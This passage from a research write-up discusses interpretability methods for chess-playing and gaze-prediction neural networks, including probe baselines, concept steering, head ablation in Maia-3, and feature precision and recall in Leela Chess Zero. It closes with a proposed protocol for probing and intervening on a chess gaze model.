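Each concept had equal numbers of positions with and without it, so guessing would score 50%. On threats, though, a probe could score roughly 90% by detecting only whether an enemy piece was on the square, without counting attackers. Every position with a threat to an enemy piece on e5 has an enemy piece there, while most positions without the threat don't. With 12 enemy pieces on 64 squares, an average square holds one about 19% of the time, so this probe would be right about 100% of the time when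 there was a threat and 81% when there wasn't. The 96% should be compared with this rough 90%. Jiao and colleagues report no probes on the raw board or on an untrained network, which would give a more exact baseline. This matters more for the claim that Maia-2 encodes threats than for their main result, the lack of change between ratings.

Jiao and colleagues then tried to get better moves from the same activations. They froze everything except the last layer, which turns activations into move predictions and holds 8.2% of the parameters. For each of 71 concepts with enough positions, they trained a new last layer to choose the best move.

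In a separate experiment, they kept the weights unchanged and amplified the sparse autoencoder features that best matched the concept. As a control, they amplified random features.

| | Original | Random steering | Concept steering | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move chosen, ratings below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| Best move chosen, ratings 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
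| Moves that ignore the concept | 93.7% | 83.8% | 48.6% | 4.1% |
| Blunders | 52.5% | 47.3% | 32.1% | 8.0% |

The last two rows cover only the ratings at which the original network hadn't yet switched to the best move. A move "ignores" a threat to a piece if it neither moves the piece nor defends it.

The new last layer receives the same activations as the old one, so any improvement must come from information that was already in those activations and that the old layer failed to turn into a good move. A new layer trained only on activations from the highest rating still raised accuracy at the lowest ratings to 80.0%, so the result doesn't depend on training on low-rating activations.

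Retraining the last layer shows that the information is available, but not that the original network uses it, because the new layer may use information that the original one ignored. Steering tests this more directly because it keeps the original last layer. Steering random features had little effect, which suggests that the improvement depends on what the features represent and not on the disturbance itself. Probe accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on average, so the network already encoded the concept before steering, and strengthening the features increased the concept's influence on the move.

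The 82.8% overstates how well one network could play from these activations, because each new layer was trained only on positions where the best move deals with one known concept. A layer trained on threats to a piece on e5 could learn to favour moving or defending that piece, which is a large hint about the best move. When Jiao and colleagues tested the layers on positions for other concepts, the layers did worse than the original network in every rating range except the lowest.

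A gaze model's probe results could stay stable while its output changes. Its gaze map might hardly respond to check because training on gaze gave the relevant features little influence. Freezing the encoder and training a new output layer to brighten only kings in check would show whether the information is available. In the 2019 model, this new layer would have to take the encoder's features as input directly rather than replace the final fusion layer, which receives only three finished gaze maps.

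### Splitting a fork into its parts

Maia-3, Maia-2's successor, treats the 64 squares as separate inputs and uses attention heads to pass information between them. Litman studied a version with eight layers of 16 heads. He removed each head in turn, recorded how much the score of a particular move changed, and calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered, weighted by the size of their effects. He repeated this with the Elo input set to each multiple of 100 from 700 to 2500.

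In knight forks, a single knight move attacks both the king and the queen. The average depth for these moves increased by 0.86 layers between the lowest and highest Elo. When Litman edited the same positions by moving the enemy king to a nearby safe square, leaving only the attack on the queen, the increase was 0.34 layers. Another edit left only the check, and the increase was 0.40 layers. Since these add up to 0.74, less than 0.86, he considers the result consistent with a fork feature whose effect is greater than the combined effects of the two separate attacks.

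Average depth increases with Elo even for quiet moves that attack nothing, so adding the two single attacks counts this general increase twice. A two-by-two comparison would correct for this by subtracting both single attacks from the fork and adding back a version with neither, but Litman's fourth version attacks two pieces other than the king and queen. As a rough substitute, we can use the increase of 0.29 layers for the network's best alternative move in similar positions. The interaction is then 0.86 − 0.40 − 0.34 + 0.29 = 0.41 layers, compared with 0.12 from the simple sum. For rook forks, the same correction changes the interaction from −0.11 to 0.15 layers.

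The experiment measures where in Maia-3 the computation that affects a move's score takes place, not whether the model has detected a fork. The score could depend on deeper heads because they detect the fork or because they evaluate its consequences. The edits are more directly useful here than the measurement, because a researcher could apply them before testing a probe for check, to see whether the probe responds to a check alone or only when the queen is also attacked.

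Removing one head at a time can also miss a head's role, because the output may change little if other parts of the network do the same job. In Litman's results, one head in an early layer contributed about equally to forks at every Elo, while the contributions of two deeper heads grew four- to eightfold as Elo rose, reaching 30% of the total effect on knight forks. The 2019 gaze model has no attention heads, so the nearest equivalent would be to replace one of the encoder's feature channels, or a group of them, with its average value.

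### Testing features against written rules

Researchers can also take the features that a sparse decomposition finds and try to work out what they represent, rather than starting with a concept and training a probe for it. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), who built Maia-3, did this in *Chessformer* by looking at the positions where each feature was most active. They found features for forks and pins, often active on the squares involved, but they call this investigation preliminary. Looking at only the strongest activations can also make a feature seem more specific than it is, because a feature that is most active on forks may respond more weakly to many other kinds of position.

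A stricter test is to write down a rule for when a feature should be active and count how often its activations match the rule. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for the Leela Chess Zero network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They calculated precision, the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall, the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature was active.

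| What the feature represents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can take | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A possible check by an enemy rook or queen within two moves | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| A check that costs a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A mate threat by the enemy queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Precision and recall are lower for the more complicated tactics. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to rules that are broader than the features, because the network may divide mate threats among many features, each for one type. The feature for a mate threat could then accurately detect a narrow pattern, like the features in ChessGPT that responded only to checks by a knight. The list published by Lin and colleagues has no feature for a king already in check.

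They also tested whether the features affect moves, and one test concerned defence, which decides whether an attacked piece hangs. In the position they studied, White can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. A black knight on g7 blocks the black rook on f7 from defending the pawn. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook covers along a row, and it was active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the capture fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. Several later features for attacks by the queen also weakened or disappeared. The pieces hadn't moved, so the probability fell because the network's internal information about defence had changed.

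Claims about hanging pieces require this kind of evidence, although this result comes from one position. The copied feature's recall was only 23.8%, so other features probably also represent defence by rooks. Lin and colleagues found that several features represented the role of White's bishop on d3, which supports the queen's capture. Three features in different layers represented the bishop's control of h7, and blocking that information in all three lowered the probability only to 23.35%. Subtracting twice their usual contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but such a strong intervention does more than remove the features and may put the network in a state that no real position would produce.

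### What researchers have done with gaze models

The closest work on photographs is by Chen and colleagues, whose weights for faces and sky came up earlier. They trained gaze models to describe each part of a picture with 1,000 internal patterns, then trained a last layer that computes a weighted sum of these patterns. They named each pattern by comparing where it was strong with labelled regions of the photographs. Since the last layer only adds, a pattern's weight shows how much the predicted gaze would change without it.

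They also made the comparison with models whose frozen features came only from object recognition in photographs. These models already gave strong positive weights to faces and actions. One round of training on gaze mainly changed the negative weights, which shifted from scenes such as bathrooms and parks towards the sky. So object recognition had already supplied much of what looked like knowledge about human attention. A chess gaze model could similarly get its information about kings and queens from an encoder that has never learned anything about chess.

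Other studies inspect features without testing relations. *Deep Gaze I* (2014) reports that its most heavily weighted feature responded to faces and the next mainly to text. In *What Catches the Eye?* (2018), He, Borji and colleagues visualised the internal features of a gaze model and concluded that gaze depends on meaning as well as on simple visual contrast. *Look Twice* (2021) switches off whole components of a gaze model, such as the one that compares the picture with the object a person is searching for. The model's designers built that component for a known purpose, so removing it shows how much it helps the model but can't reveal a concept the network learned by itself.

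A large change in a chess model's map after steering would show that the model can respond, but not that players respond in the same way. In *Guiding human gaze with convolutional neural networks* (2017), researchers altered pictures to change where DeepGaze predicted people would look, then recorded where 23 people looked in 72 pictures. DeepGaze usually predicted much larger changes than the recordings showed. In one case, it predicted far less gaze on a face, but people kept looking at the face.

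### A protocol for a chess gaze model

A researcher could train the probe on positions labelled by a program, without eye-tracking, so there is no shortage of data for this part.

The first step is to train a probe for check on the activations at the king's location, at several depths of the model. The training data should contain equal numbers of checks and non-checks from ordinary games, matched for piece count. The test data should be matched sets held out from training, including sets with blocked lines and different attackers. Training the same probe on the picture, on the encoder with random weights and on the encoder with photograph weights provides three baselines. A layer should be studied further only if its probe clearly beats the probe on the picture. If it also beats both encoder baselines, training on gaze or chess has made check easier to read from the activations.

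Next, turn the probe into an intervention. Its weights define a direction in the space of activations. Let $u$ be that direction, scaled to length 1, and let $a = u^{T}z$ be the position of a board's activations $z$ along it. If $\bar a_0$ and $\bar a_1$ are the average positions for boards without and with a check, the researcher can remove or add the signal for check with

$$z_{\text{removed}} = z + (\bar a_0 - a)\,u, \qquad z_{\text{added}} = z + (\bar a_1 - a)\,u$$

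and let the rest of the model compute a gaze map from the changed activations. Using averages from real boards keeps the signal in its normal range. McGrath and colleagues warn that changing activations can otherwise push a network into unfamiliar states and produce incoherent results.

Suppose the check sets give an interaction of 4 percentage points in the predicted gaze on the king. If removing the check direction from the activations reduces the interaction to 1 point, three quarters of the model's response depends on that direction. The researcher should repeat the removal with many random directions, changing the activations by the same amount each time. If those removals also reduce the interaction to about 1 point, the effect is not specific to the check direction. Removing the check direction should also leave the rest of the map mostly unchanged and have little effect on boards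 without a check.

Adding the signal to a board without a check should then change the map in the way that a real check does. More gaze on the king is not enough, because the direction might simply control how bright a piece is. Three comparisons can help to rule this out:

- Add the same signal at the location of a knight or a rook. If the piece brightens as much as the king did, the direction probably controls brightness or represents attacks in general.
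- Add a signal for a different fact that a probe can read equally well, such as whether the king has castled. It should not reproduce the effect of a check.
- Compare the whole change in the map with the change between real matched boards. If a real check makes the model predict less gaze on the king and more on the squares beside it, the added signal should do the same.

The last comparison needs some care in the 2019 model, because its decoder can spread a change at the king's location only a short way across the board. Adding the signal there could not increase the predicted gaze on a distant attacker, even if a real check does.

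If adding the signal changes the map but removing it doesn't, the model probably has other information about the check, as ChessGPT did when the plus sign was missing. The researcher can train a new probe after each removal and remove the direction it finds too, until no new probe does better than the one trained on the raw picture. If the probe succeeds but neither intervention changes the map, the layer holds the information in a form that the rest of the model seems not to use. To test whether an output layer could use it, the researcher can train a new one on some of the matched sets and test it on others.

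To test for hanging pieces, the researcher would read the activations at the attacked piece and use the two-by-two sets that vary the attacker and the defender. Among attacked pieces, the probe should distinguish undefended ones from defended ones. If unattacked pieces were included, the probe could succeed by detecting attacks alone, just as a probe for threats on e5 can do well by detecting a piece on e5.
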